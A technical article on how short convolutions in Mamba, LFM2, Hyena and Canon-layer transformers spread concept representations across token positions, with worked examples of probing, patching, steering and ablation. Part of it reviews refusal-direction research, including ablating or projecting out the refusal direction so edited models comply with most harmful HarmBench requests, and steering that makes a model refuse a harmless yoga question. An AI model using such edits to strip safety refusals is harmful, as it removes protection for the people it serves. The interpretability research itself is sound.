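# How short causal convolutions spread concept representations across neighbouring token positions

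## How a concept is located and edited at one token position

A language model turns a text into a row of vectors, one for each token (a small piece of the text), and updates them layer by layer to predict the next token. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, often look for a concept in one of these vectors, such as harmfulness or the city where a landmark stands, and then try to strengthen it, remove it or swap it for another. They developed most of their methods on transformers, in which attention carries information between tokens. Many newer models also contain a short causal convolution, which mixes each vector with the two or three before it. If this spreads a concept into neighbouring vectors, a method that works on only one vector may miss it.

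### Positions, blocks and the residual stream

Text is split into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks, and the special markers that a chat template puts around the user's message. Each token occupies one token position, and the model keeps a separate vector for that position at every layer. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Each block then computes another vector, the block output, and adds it to the existing one. The running sum is the residual stream. Some papers call the point where a block adds its output the write site.

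Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one transformer layer as two such additions:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

Here $i$ is the token position and $l$ is the layer. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, takes only the vector at position $i$. Attention takes every vector from position 1 up to $i$, which makes it the transformer's token mixer, the part that moves information between positions. It is causal because it uses no vectors from positions after $i$. Each block adds its output to the sum, so whatever a block contributes at position $i$ in layer 5 is still part of the sum in layer 20, unless a later block's output cancels it.

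### Concepts as directions

An activation is the vector a model computes at a given place during a given run. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the component of an activation along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. This is a working assumption, but it has had a good deal of practical success.

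The usual way to find a concept direction is difference-in-means. One collects a set of prompts $D_+$ in which the concept is present and a set $D_-$ in which it is absent, runs the model on both, and subtracts the average activations:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{t \in D_+} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{t \in D_-} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Dividing $r$ by its length gives the unit vector $v$. The formula has position and layer indices, so a concept's difference-in-means direction is defined only for a specific position and layer.

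The formula also picks up anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They wrote pairs of questions that share a template and differ only in the phrase that should make the model decline to answer, such as a question about the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and the same question about an invented novel. Directions from 64 such pairs shifted the model's behaviour more than directions from unrelated datasets did. A weak steering effect may therefore come from a badly estimated direction, and one should rule that out before attributing the effect to the architecture.

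### Probing, patching, steering and ablation

Linear probing fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the sign of $w \cdot x + b$ predicts a label for the activation $x$. For example, a probe fitted to the last-token activations of a few hundred prompts labelled "harmful" or "harmless" can then classify new prompts. An accurate probe shows that the information is available at that position, but testing whether the model uses it there requires intervening on the activation.

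Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from another prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" while the experimenter stores its activations. It then processes "The Colosseum is in" twice, first normally and then with one stored Eiffel Tower activation in place of its own. If the patch moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information that affects the answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the move by the difference between the two answers' logits (the scores from which the model computes its probabilities), on a scale where 0 matches the unpatched Colosseum run and 1 matches the Eiffel Tower run.

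The result of activation patching can depend on its direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes "denoising", which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, from "noising", which puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the original is necessary. If either of two components is enough on its own, like the inputs of an OR gate, noising only one changes nothing. Similarly, if a model holds usable copies of a concept at two positions, an experimenter who corrupts one copy and sees no effect could wrongly conclude that its position is irrelevant.

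Steering adds a multiple of the concept direction while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

When Arditi and colleagues added a refusal direction to Gemma 7B's activations, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga can be dangerous.

Directional ablation removes the component along the direction and leaves the rest alone:

$$x' = x - v\,(v \cdot x)$$

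After the refusal direction was ablated, Llama-3 8B wrote a defamatory article that it had previously refused to write. For a two-dimensional example of the arithmetic, take $v = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, which has length 1, and $x = (3,\ 1)$. The component of $x$ along $v$ is $1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6$. Steering with $\alpha = 5$ gives $(6,\ 5)$ and raises the component to 7.6. Ablation gives $(3,\ 1) - 2.6\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = (1.44,\ -1.08)$, whose component along $v$ is zero. Ablation needs no choice of strength. It also leaves an activation unchanged if it has no component along $v$, whereas steering alters every activation it is applied to.

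### Two senses of "single-position"

"Single-position" can describe either how a method estimates a direction or where it edits activations. A single-position estimate is a direction computed from activations at one token position. A single-position edit applies steering, ablation or patching at one token position, while an all-position edit applies the same step at every position. A method can use either without the other, and the best-known result in this literature combines a single-position estimate with an all-position edit.

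That result is the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, who studied what makes chat models refuse harmful requests, using 13 open models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer and every post-instruction position, meaning each template token after the user's message. These positions are close to the reply, and they hold the same tokens in every prompt, so the harmful and harmless averages at each position are computed over the same token.

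From these candidates, they chose for each model the vector whose ablation suppressed refusal most, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to make the model refuse harmless requests, ablating it had to leave the model's behaviour on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and it could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only encode the opening word of a refusal. In nine of the 13 models, the chosen vector came from the last token of the prompt. In Gemma 2B it came from the second-to-last token, and in Yi 6B and the two Llama-3 models it came from the fifth-to-last, which in Llama-3 is the marker that closes the user's turn.

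The edits were much broader. For steering, they added the vector at one layer but at all token positions. For ablation, they removed it at all positions and all layers, after the attention step as well as after the MLP step. They also found an equivalent change to the weights, in which they projected the direction out of every matrix that adds to the residual stream:

$$W'_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} - v\,v^{\mathsf T} W_{\text{out}}$$

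Since a transformer uses the same weights at every position, this version necessarily applies the edit at all of them. It worked better in some models than in others. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of requests under its default system prompt. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with only 22.6% under its own default prompt, but with 79.9% without a system prompt.

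So the experiments are strong evidence that a direction estimated at one position can control refusal. They don't show whether removing it at that one position would have been enough, because it was removed in many places at once and the results don't separate the effects. Later papers mostly kept this design. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, describe editing at all token positions as common practice and follow it. Patching studies vary more in which positions they edit. Zhang and Nanda patched only the last token of the landmark's name when they looked for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They patched attention heads at all positions when they studied how GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete a sentence.

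### How many directions refusal needs

The 2024 paper's claim that refusal is controlled by a "single direction" is separate from the question of token positions, and later work has qualified it. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent instead of averaging and found several refusal directions that work independently of one another, as well as multi-dimensional cones in which every direction controls refusal. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, also extracted multi-dimensional subspaces from Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models.

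One direction is still often enough for control. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, which ranged from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of these directions had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction), yet steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones. Ablation showed clearer differences between the directions. With the safety direction removed, the models still refused vague, unsupported and humanizing requests roughly 30 to 50% of the time. Itai and colleagues found that their directions for ambiguous, unanswerable and harmful questions shared a component, which offers a partial explanation for the similar steering effects.

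In the most recent test, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that one dimension was enough to induce and suppress safety refusals in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Five dimensions were not enough for refusals of ordinary requests, which the team elicited by instructing the model to refuse. In the Qwen model, the larger ablations also made the replies less coherent, so the failure may be partly due to how they extracted the subspace. They, too, took their directions from the last token.

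### Attention already moves concepts around

Transformers move information about a concept away from the position of its own word even without convolutions. In the refusal work, the harmful content of a prompt is in the instruction, but the refusal direction appears at a template token that has no content of its own, so something must have carried the information there.

In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues projected the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) at the last position onto the refusal direction, and picked out the eight heads that contributed most. On ordinary harmful prompts, these heads attended mainly to the instruction tokens. When the prompt ended in an adversarial suffix, a string of apparent nonsense that defeats refusal, their attention shifted to the suffix and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped. The analysis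 covers only one suffix in one small model, but it shows how attention heads carry the refusal concept from one position to another.

In GPT-2 small, the copying is more literal. When a sentence mentions John and Mary and John gives a book to somebody, a few "name mover" heads at the last token copy whatever they attend to. Zhang and Nanda measured an average attention weight of 0.58 on the correct name over 500 prompts.

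A later token position may encode a different concept from an earlier one. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the instruction with the last token of the whole prompt in Llama2-Chat 7B, Llama3-Instruct 8B and Qwen2-Instruct 7B. Both positions can attend to the entire instruction, but activations at the end of the instruction clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt clustered mainly by whether the model would refuse it. Deleting the template tokens in between cut Llama3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%, with smaller drops in the other two models.

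They also tested whether the two directions have different effects by following a harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction pushed the model towards answering "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction still tended to produce "No". A researcher who measures a few tokens later may therefore capture a different concept.

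The transformer component most similar to a short convolution is a "previous token head", an attention head that copies from one position back. Heimersheim and Nanda build a toy circuit around one. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two. In this circuit, replacing "Nobel" at its own position before the first layer prevents the correct completion. Replacing it at the same position after the first layer has no effect, because the head has already copied the embedding to the position of "Peace". Even in a model without convolutions, then, the effect of an edit depends on its layer as well as its position.

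A model with short convolutions should therefore be compared with a transformer in which heads like these already move concepts between positions. An attention head's weights depend on the input tokens, so the same head can copy from the neighbouring token in one sentence and from forty tokens back in the next, whereas a short convolution's weights are fixed after training and apply at the same few distances to every token. The remaining question is how adding this fixed local mixing affects a concept at one position and the methods that look for it there.

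## Where short convolutions sit in Mamba, Hyena, LFM2 and models with Canon layers

A short causal convolution replaces the vector at each position with a weighted sum of that vector and a few earlier ones:

$$h'_t = \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} w_j \odot h_{t-j}$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector that enters the convolution at position $t$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. $K$ is the number of taps, usually three or four. The tap $w_j$ holds one weight for each channel (entry of the vector) at lag $j$, meaning $j$ positions back. The convolution doesn't mix channels, and it treats positions before the start of the text as zeros.

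In a tutorial on Mamba, Danielle and Paulo apply a small filter to the single-channel sequence 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. With weights 3, 2 and −1 at lags 0, 1 and 2, the output is 12, 23, 24, 28, 32, 36. The second value is 3·5 + 2·4, and the third is 3·6 + 2·5 − 4. PyTorch, which researchers use for most of these models, stores the weights in the opposite order, with the current token's weight last. It is easy to get this order wrong when reading the weights of a trained model.

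The convolution formula is nearly the same across these architectures. They differ in which vector they convolve, what they do with the result, and how the result gets back to the residual stream.

### Mamba and Gated DeltaNet

Mamba is a state-space model, which carries earlier tokens forward in a recurrent state of fixed size instead of attending to them. One Mamba block computes

$$(u_t, z_t) = W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(x_t), \qquad c_t = \mathrm{SiLU}\Big(b + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j \odot u_{t-j}\Big)$$

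$$y_t = \mathrm{Scan}(c_1,\dots,c_t), \qquad x_t^{\text{new}} = x_t + W_{\text{out}}\big(y_t \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(z_t)\big)$$

The Mamba block normalises the residual vector $x_t$ and projects it into two wider vectors, $u_t$ and $z_t$. It applies a four-tap convolution with a bias $b$ to $u_t$, followed by SiLU, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The other vector, $z_t$, skips the convolution and acts as a gate at the end of the block. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, $u_t$ has 5,120 channels, so each block's convolution has 20,480 weights and 5,120 biases.

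The scan is the state-space part. For each channel it updates a small state $s$ and reads from it:

$$s_t = \bar{A}_t \odot s_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t\, c_t, \qquad y_t = C_t \cdot s_t + D\, c_t$$

Mamba computes $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ from the convolved vector, so the convolution affects both what enters the state and how much of the old state survives. Content from any earlier token can reach $y_t$ through the state. Content from the previous three tokens can also reach it directly through the taps, so an experiment that blocks only one route doesn't fully isolate $y_t$ from those tokens.

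Mamba2, the successor, also runs the vectors that become $B$ and $C$ through the convolution. The gate still skips it.

Gated DeltaNet stores its past in a matrix $S_t$ that maps keys to values. At each token it updates this memory by

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\mathsf T})\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\mathsf T}$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ fades the whole memory, the term in brackets erases some of what is stored under the key $k_t$, and the last term writes the new value $v_t$. Queries address the memory in the same way as keys when reading from it. In *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026), a variant developed at NVIDIA, the query, key and value each go through a linear projection, a short causal convolution and SiLU before the update. The block then normalises what it reads from memory, multiplies it by a gate, projects it back to the model's width and adds it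 to the residual stream. Because the convolution comes before the write, a token's key can already contain information about the tokens just before it.

### Hyena, and RWKV's token shift

Hyena, which Poli and colleagues introduced in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), combines short and long convolutions. It makes several linear projections of its input and passes each through a short filter, which has three taps by default in the released code. It then alternates elementwise gates with long filters that can reach back over the whole sequence, and ends with an output projection. A small network generates the long filters from the position index, because learning a separate weight for every lag would take too many parameters. The short filters serve the same purpose as Mamba's, and the long filters replace its scan.

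RWKV, a recurrent language model by Peng and colleagues (2023), has a two-token relative of the short convolution, called token shift:

$$x'_t = \mu \odot x_t + (1-\mu) \odot x_{t-1}$$

This is the general formula with two taps that sum to one in every channel. RWKV applies it to the normalised input before the projections, with a separate $\mu$ for each projection, in both the block that mixes tokens over long distances and the feed-forward block. More recently, Mamba-3 moved a two-token mix into the recurrence. As Hatamizadeh and colleagues write the update, each step adds the previous token's key and value to the state alongside the current token's, with weights that depend on the input.

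### LFM2

In most blocks of LFM2, a family of small models for phones and laptops, the convolution is the only token mixer. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) defines the block in four steps. A linear map turns the input into three vectors, $B$, $C$ and $\tilde{h}$. The block multiplies $\tilde{h}$ by $B$, runs a three-tap convolution over the product, multiplies the result by $C$ and applies an output projection. Written out for one position, this is

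$$o_t = W_{\text{out}}\Big(C_t \odot \sum_{j=0}^{2} w_j \odot B_{t-j} \odot \tilde{h}_{t-j}\Big)$$

The gate $B$ comes from the token that supplies the content, and $C$ from the token that receives it. So although the taps are fixed after training, how much content passes between two adjacent words depends on both tokens, and could be a lot in one sentence and almost nothing in another.

LFM2 uses attention for longer distances, but only in a minority of its layers. The 350M, 700M and 1.2B models each have 6 attention layers and 10 gated convolution layers, the 2.6B model has 8 and 22, and the 8.3B mixture-of-experts model has 6 and 18. A mixture-of-experts model runs only a few of its feed-forward networks for each token.

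### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, took the convolution out of these blocks and made it a component that fits into any architecture, including an ordinary transformer. He calls it a Canon layer, after the musical form in which voices repeat a melody at fixed delays. It normally has four taps and no activation function. A transformer layer of width $d$ has four places for it:

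| Point | What the convolution acts on | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Canon-A | The normalised input to attention | $d$ |
| Canon-B | The queries, keys and values | $3d$ |
| Canon-C | The normalised input to the MLP | $d$ |
| Canon-D | The MLP's hidden vector, before its activation | $4d$, or $\tfrac{16}{3}d$ in a gated MLP |

Canon-ABCD uses all four points. In this scheme, the convolutions built into Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet are partial versions of Canon-B. Points C and D are more unusual because they let the MLP, which otherwise works on one position at a time, receive content from the previous three positions.

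Most of Allen-Zhu's models add a residual link around the convolution:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j \odot h_{t-j}$$

The residual link only changes the current token's weight from $w_0$ to $1 + w_0$, so the versions with and without it can express the same functions, but they train differently. Transformers trained more slowly and less stably without the link. It mattered less in linear-attention models, which did better on some tasks without it. The exact values of the weights seem less important, since even fixed random weights helped noticeably, but sharing one weight per lag across all channels could make a model worse.

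### The residual stream keeps its own vector

The name "residual link" invites a misunderstanding. At point A, the $h_t$ in the link is the normalised copy of the residual vector that goes into attention, and the link preserves that copy inside the block. The residual stream itself runs around the whole block, with or without the link. The same is true of the other designs above. If $n_t$ stands for the normalised residual vector, they all have the form

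$$x_t^{(l+1)} = x_t^{(l)} + F^{(l)}(n_t, n_{t-1}, n_{t-2}, \dots)$$

where $F$ contains the convolution and everything the block does before and after it. The old vector $x_t$ enters the sum with a coefficient of exactly 1, and the mixture of neighbouring positions arrives as an addition.

A convolution applied to the stream itself would look quite different:

$$x_t^{(l+1)} = \sum_{j} w_j \odot x_{t-j}^{(l)}$$

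This would replace every position's vector with a blend at every layer, and after a few layers each vector might retain little that was specific to its own position. None of the designs here does this. When a block carries information from position $t-1$ to position $t$, the vector at $t-1$ keeps its own content, and position $t$ receives a copy altered by the block's projections, gates and activation functions.

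Where a researcher reads an activation therefore matters more than in a transformer without convolutions. Mamba's $c_t$, taken just after the convolution, directly combines information from four positions, while the residual vector at the same position is that position's own running sum plus the current block's output.

Some newer designs move the convolution to the end of the block. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) describes two, Inkling and Marin 535B-A23B, which convolve the outputs of attention and of the MLP just before adding them to the residual stream. Part of what a block computed at position $t-1$ is therefore also added at position $t$, with each channel only rescaled. This is closer to a literal copy than in Mamba, but the copy is still summed with what is already at position $t$.

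Zhang (2026), in *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures*, would replace short convolutions and Canon layers with attention over a short window, so that the weights depend on the tokens. The proposed block also adds the resulting mixture to an unchanged residual vector. The paper contains no experiments, so we don't know whether this would work better.

### Associative recall

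The standard argument for local mixing concerns associative recall, in which a model is given [A][B] … [A] and should predict [B]. If "Marie Curie" appears in a text and "Marie" appears again later, "Curie" is a good guess for the next word.

A transformer needs two steps to do this. Attention is causal, so the vector at the first "Marie" contains nothing about the next word, and a head at the second "Marie" can't get "Curie" from it. Instead, an attention head in one layer copies "Marie" into the position of "Curie", as in the previous-token circuits of the last section. In a later layer, another head at the second "Marie" finds the position that now carries "preceded by Marie" and copies "Curie" from it. Interpretability researchers call this second head an induction head.

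A short convolution on the keys makes the first step unnecessary. The key at the position of "Curie" becomes

$$k'_t = w_0 \odot k_{\text{Curie}} + w_1 \odot k_{\text{Marie}}$$

and a query from the second "Marie" can match the second term straight away. The value at that position still says "Curie", so one attention layer is enough.

Olsson and colleagues tested a version of this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), before Canon layers existed. They wanted to know whether induction heads cause a sudden improvement that transformers show early in training, when they become much better at using the preceding text. They gave each attention head a "smeared key",

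$$k'_t = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_t + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{t-1}$$

where $\alpha$ is a single learned number per head and $\sigma$ squeezes it to between 0 and 1. In effect this is a two-tap convolution on the keys, with the same weight in every channel. One-layer transformers normally don't show the sudden improvement, but with smeared keys they did, and in larger models it came earlier. This fits the explanation that getting the previous token into the key is the hard part of learning recall.

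Allen-Zhu compared the vector widths needed for a small copying test on sequences of 500 tokens. A one-layer transformer with rotary position encoding (RoPE, the usual way to encode the distance between tokens in attention) needed vectors of at least 128 entries. Vectors of 16 entries were enough for a two-layer transformer or a one-layer transformer with Canon. A plain one-layer model can solve the task by collecting most of the context at one position and using the MLP to work out the answer, but this takes a much wider vector.

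The convolution also helps recurrent models because their state has to compress the whole past into a fixed number of entries. With the convolution, the state doesn't have to keep the last three tokens as well.

### Small models with and without the convolution

Recall explains little of the benefit that Allen-Zhu found. He trained small models, the largest about the size of GPT-2 small, on artificial tasks that each require one skill. In the task for reasoning depth, the model reads a shuffled list of links between nodes and must name the node $k$ links on from a given node, without writing down the intermediate steps. In one version of this task, a plain RoPE transformer scored near zero at four links, while the same transformer with Canon-ABCD scored above 50% at eight. The convolutions increased its parameter count by about 0.5%.

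Allen-Zhu concludes that most of Canon's benefit comes from faster learning of multi-step tasks in the later layers. By his account, a plain transformer could reach similar accuracy with enough training. The gain was much larger than would be expected if Canon only saved one attention layer, and Canon layers in the first block alone recovered just a small part of it. In some runs, the learning curves with and without Canon were nearly identical for a single link and differed only for two or more links.

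Allen-Zhu also trained models without the convolutions they normally have. Without its convolution, Mamba2 dropped to the level of gated linear attention (GLA), the simplest recurrent model in the comparison, both on the artificial tasks and in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary text. He takes this to mean that the convolution contributes more to Mamba2 than the state-space part does. But GLA also has a recurrent memory, so the result shows only that Mamba2's particular kind of memory adds little over GLA's once the convolution is gone, not that Mamba2 could do without a memory.

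Gated DeltaNet depended less on its convolution. Without it, the model failed at arithmetic with memorised facts and at generating text from a nested grammar, but it did about as well on tasks that only required following links in the prompt. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on text, removing the convolution made hardly any difference.

Liquid AI arrived at short convolutions through an automated architecture search, which scored candidates on more than 50 internal evaluations and measured their speed and memory use on a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop processor. The search repeatedly selected gated short convolutions with a few attention layers. Adding state-space or linear-attention layers didn't improve overall quality within the same speed and memory limits. This agrees with Allen-Zhu's results, although the LFM2 report doesn't give scores for the rejected designs. The conclusion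 applies to models that have to run quickly on small devices.

### Results at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters

Artificial tasks can exaggerate differences, and Allen-Zhu's first attempt to confirm the gains on ordinary text was inconclusive. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, RoPE transformers with and without Canon layers performed about the same, and changing the random seed could move some benchmark scores by several points.

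Allen-Zhu then trained 64 larger models on one to two trillion tokens. He released the results in 2025 and wrote them up later. Sixteen of the models are transformers, which he compared in four settings at two learning rates each. The table gives the better score from the two learning rates, for the average of 13 standard benchmarks and for MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge.

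| Parameters / training tokens | 13-benchmark average, without → with Canon | MMLU, without → with Canon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B / 1T | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 |
| 1.3B / 2T | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 |
| 3B / 1T | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 |
| 8B / 1T | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but in every setting the worse Canon run beat the better plain run on the 13-benchmark average. At 8 billion parameters, the Canon model reached the plain model's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer training tokens, and the saving ranges from 25 to 34% under reasonable changes to the calculation. Canon-ABCD adds at most 0.15% to the parameters of these models and, with optimised code, makes a training step 2 to 3% slower.

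There are two reasons for caution. Allen-Zhu used a single random seed and relied on the two learning rates to show that the results are stable. The Canon models also apply RoPE to only a quarter of each attention head's dimensions, unlike the plain ones, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the Canon layers and the changed position encoding. This matters especially in a test where the model has to recall one of five birth years scattered through 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 39.8% to 93.1%, but some of the test prompts were longer than its training texts, and Allen-Zhu thinks the reduced RoPE probably helps at such lengths.

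The other 48 runs compare recurrent models that already have a built-in convolution, with and without Canon-A, C and D. Gated DeltaNet led GLA by up to 1.1 points on the 13-benchmark average without these extra layers, but the two were within 0.3 points of each other with them. Mamba2 gained little, and at 1.3 billion parameters its MMLU score fell from 45.4 to 43.1. Allen-Zhu suggests that the more elaborate memories of Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2 may largely be another form of local mixing.

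That is plausible for the standard benchmarks, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues have evidence that it doesn't fully hold for retrieval from long texts. They trained a version of their 1.3-billion-parameter model that kept its gates but no longer erased old content before writing. It stayed competitive at language modelling but lost 7 to 18 points on three tests that require finding a specific item in a long text. They didn't add Canon layers, which could recover part of the loss, but a four-token window seems unlikely to recover all of it when the item is thousands of tokens back.

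### How common these convolutions are

Language models used short convolutions before Mamba. Primer, a transformer variant from 2021, applied one to its queries, keys and values, and H3, a state-space model from 2022, used one that later designs adopted. By 2025, some large open models used them through hybrid architectures, which combine attention with Mamba2 or Gated DeltaNet layers. Falcon-H1 (May 2025, up to about 34 billion parameters) runs Mamba2 and attention in parallel, and Qwen3-Next (September 2025, 80 billion) alternates Gated DeltaNet with attention. Liquid AI says recent efficient architectures typically combine short convolutions, a recurrent or linear-attention layer, and some ordinary attention.

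In 2026, short convolutions also appeared in very large models without recurrent layers. Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab, applies them to its keys, values and block outputs. Marin 535B-A23B applies them to its keys and block outputs. The technique has therefore spread well beyond small research models, but we can't tell from these examples what share of models use it, and the companies behind the leading closed models mostly don't publish their architectures.

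Allen-Zhu's 16 transformers, whose weights are public, are probably the most useful models for studying how convolutions affect concept representations. They form eight matched pairs with and without Canon layers, at 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and both models in each pair were trained on the same data in the same order. An experimenter could run the same probe or single-position edit on both models in a pair, although a difference might also come from the reduced RoPE. They are base models without chat training, so they are better suited to experiments on facts and recall than on refusal. The weights of the 48 recurrent models are not public, so studying those models would require retraining them from the published recipes.

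## What a short convolution does to a concept vector

Suppose the vector that enters a short convolution at position $t$ contains a concept: an amount $c$ of a unit vector $v$, on top of everything else the vector holds. Because the convolution is linear, we can follow the concept separately from the rest. Let $r_s$ be the vector at position $s$ without the concept, so that $h_t = r_t + c\,v$ and $h_s = r_s$ everywhere else. The output $j$ positions after $t$ is then

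$$h'_{t+j} = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} w_i \odot r_{t+j-i} \;+\; c\,(w_j \odot v), \qquad j = 0, \dots, K-1$$

The sum is the convolution's output without the concept, and the last term is the concept's contribution. A concept at position $t$ therefore becomes $K$ copies, one at each position from $t$ to $t+K-1$, and each copy depends on a single tap. Earlier positions receive nothing because the convolution is causal, and later ones are out of range.

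### A two-channel example

Take a convolution with two channels and three taps, and a concept $v = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ with strength 10, which enters as $(6,\ 8)$.

| Position | Tap | Copy of the concept | Length of the copy | Component along $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | $w_0 = (1,\ 0.5)$ | $(6,\ 4)$ | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| $t+1$ | $w_1 = (0.5,\ -0.5)$ | $(3,\ -4)$ | 5 | −1.4 |
| $t+2$ | $w_2 = (0,\ 0.25)$ | $(0,\ 2)$ | 2 | 1.6 |

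The copy at $t+1$ is half as long as the original, so the next token receives a good deal of information about the concept. A probe for $v$ misses most of it. The probe reads −1.4, which looks like a slight absence of the concept, because the rest of the copy, with length 4.8, is perpendicular to $v$. At $t+2$ the copy is much shorter, but the reading is higher. A researcher who runs one fixed probe along the sentence would therefore misjudge where the concept went. A probe along the copy's own direction, $(0.6,\ -0.8)$, would read the full 5 at $t+1$.

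We can work out in general how far a tap turns a concept. Since $v$ has length 1, the squares of its entries add up to 1 and can serve as weights in an average:

$$v \cdot (w_j \odot v) = \sum_i w_{j,i}\, v_i^2 = m_j, \qquad \lVert w_j \odot v \rVert^2 = m_j^2 + s_j^2$$

Here $m_j$ is the average weight in tap $j$, with each channel counted according to how much of the concept it carries, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the same weights. The copy has a component $c\,m_j$ along the original direction and a perpendicular component of length $c\,s_j$. For the lag-1 tap in the example, $m_1 = -0.14$ and $s_1 = 0.48$.

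A copy keeps its direction (or exactly reverses it) only if the tap has the same weight in every channel the concept uses. If positive and negative weights balance out, the copy is almost perpendicular to the original. With independent random weights that average zero, and a concept spread evenly over the 5,120 channels of the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, their cosine similarity would typically be about 0.014 in magnitude. Trained taps aren't random, so real copies could fall anywhere between these extremes, and one has to compute the angle from the model's weights.

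So far, the concept has been present at only one position, as a name might be. Other concepts, such as the language of the text, may be present at every position in a long stretch. The copies from neighbouring tokens then add up to $c\,(w_0 + w_1 + w_2) \odot v$, which is $(9,\ 2)$ in the example, with a component of 7.0 along $v$. This is close to the earlier value of 6.8 at position $t$, so the same probe would work about as well. Copies can also cancel if $w_1$ is roughly $-w_0$ and the other taps are small, in which case the convolution responds to a long-lasting concept only where it begins and just after it ends.

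### Stay, shift or smear

A concept stays at its original position if its copy at lag 0 is much longer than the others. It shifts to a later position if the copy at lag 1 (or, less often, a later lag) is much longer than the others. It smears across positions if several copies have comparable lengths. The table below gives taps that produce each outcome for the same concept, and its last row is the example above.

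| Outcome | $w_0$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Copy lengths at $t$, $t+1$, $t+2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | $(1,\ 0.9)$ | $(0.1,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 0.1)$ | 9.4, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Shift | $(0.1,\ 0)$ | $(0.9,\ 1)$ | $(0,\ 0.1)$ | 0.6, 9.7, 0.8 |
| Smear | $(1,\ 0.5)$ | $(0.5,\ -0.5)$ | $(0,\ 0.25)$ | 7.2, 5, 2 |

Shifts and smears both occur in trained models. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a convolution in Mamba-370M that shifts names one position forward. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Mamba-130M that merges two neighbouring tokens into the position after them.

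The outcome depends on the concept as well as the taps. With $w_0 = (1,\ 0)$ and $w_1 = (0,\ 1)$, a concept that uses only the first channel stays at $t$, and one that uses only the second channel shifts to $t+1$. Our $v$ uses both, so it splits into $(6,\ 0)$ at $t$ and $(0,\ 8)$ at $t+1$. For a particular concept, $\lVert w_j \odot v \rVert$ measures the size of the copy at $t+j$. The obvious summary of a trained convolution, averaging each tap over all channels, would suggest that every concept spreads equally across both positions. Even with the size of each copy known, a later layer may ignore a large copy and use a small one.

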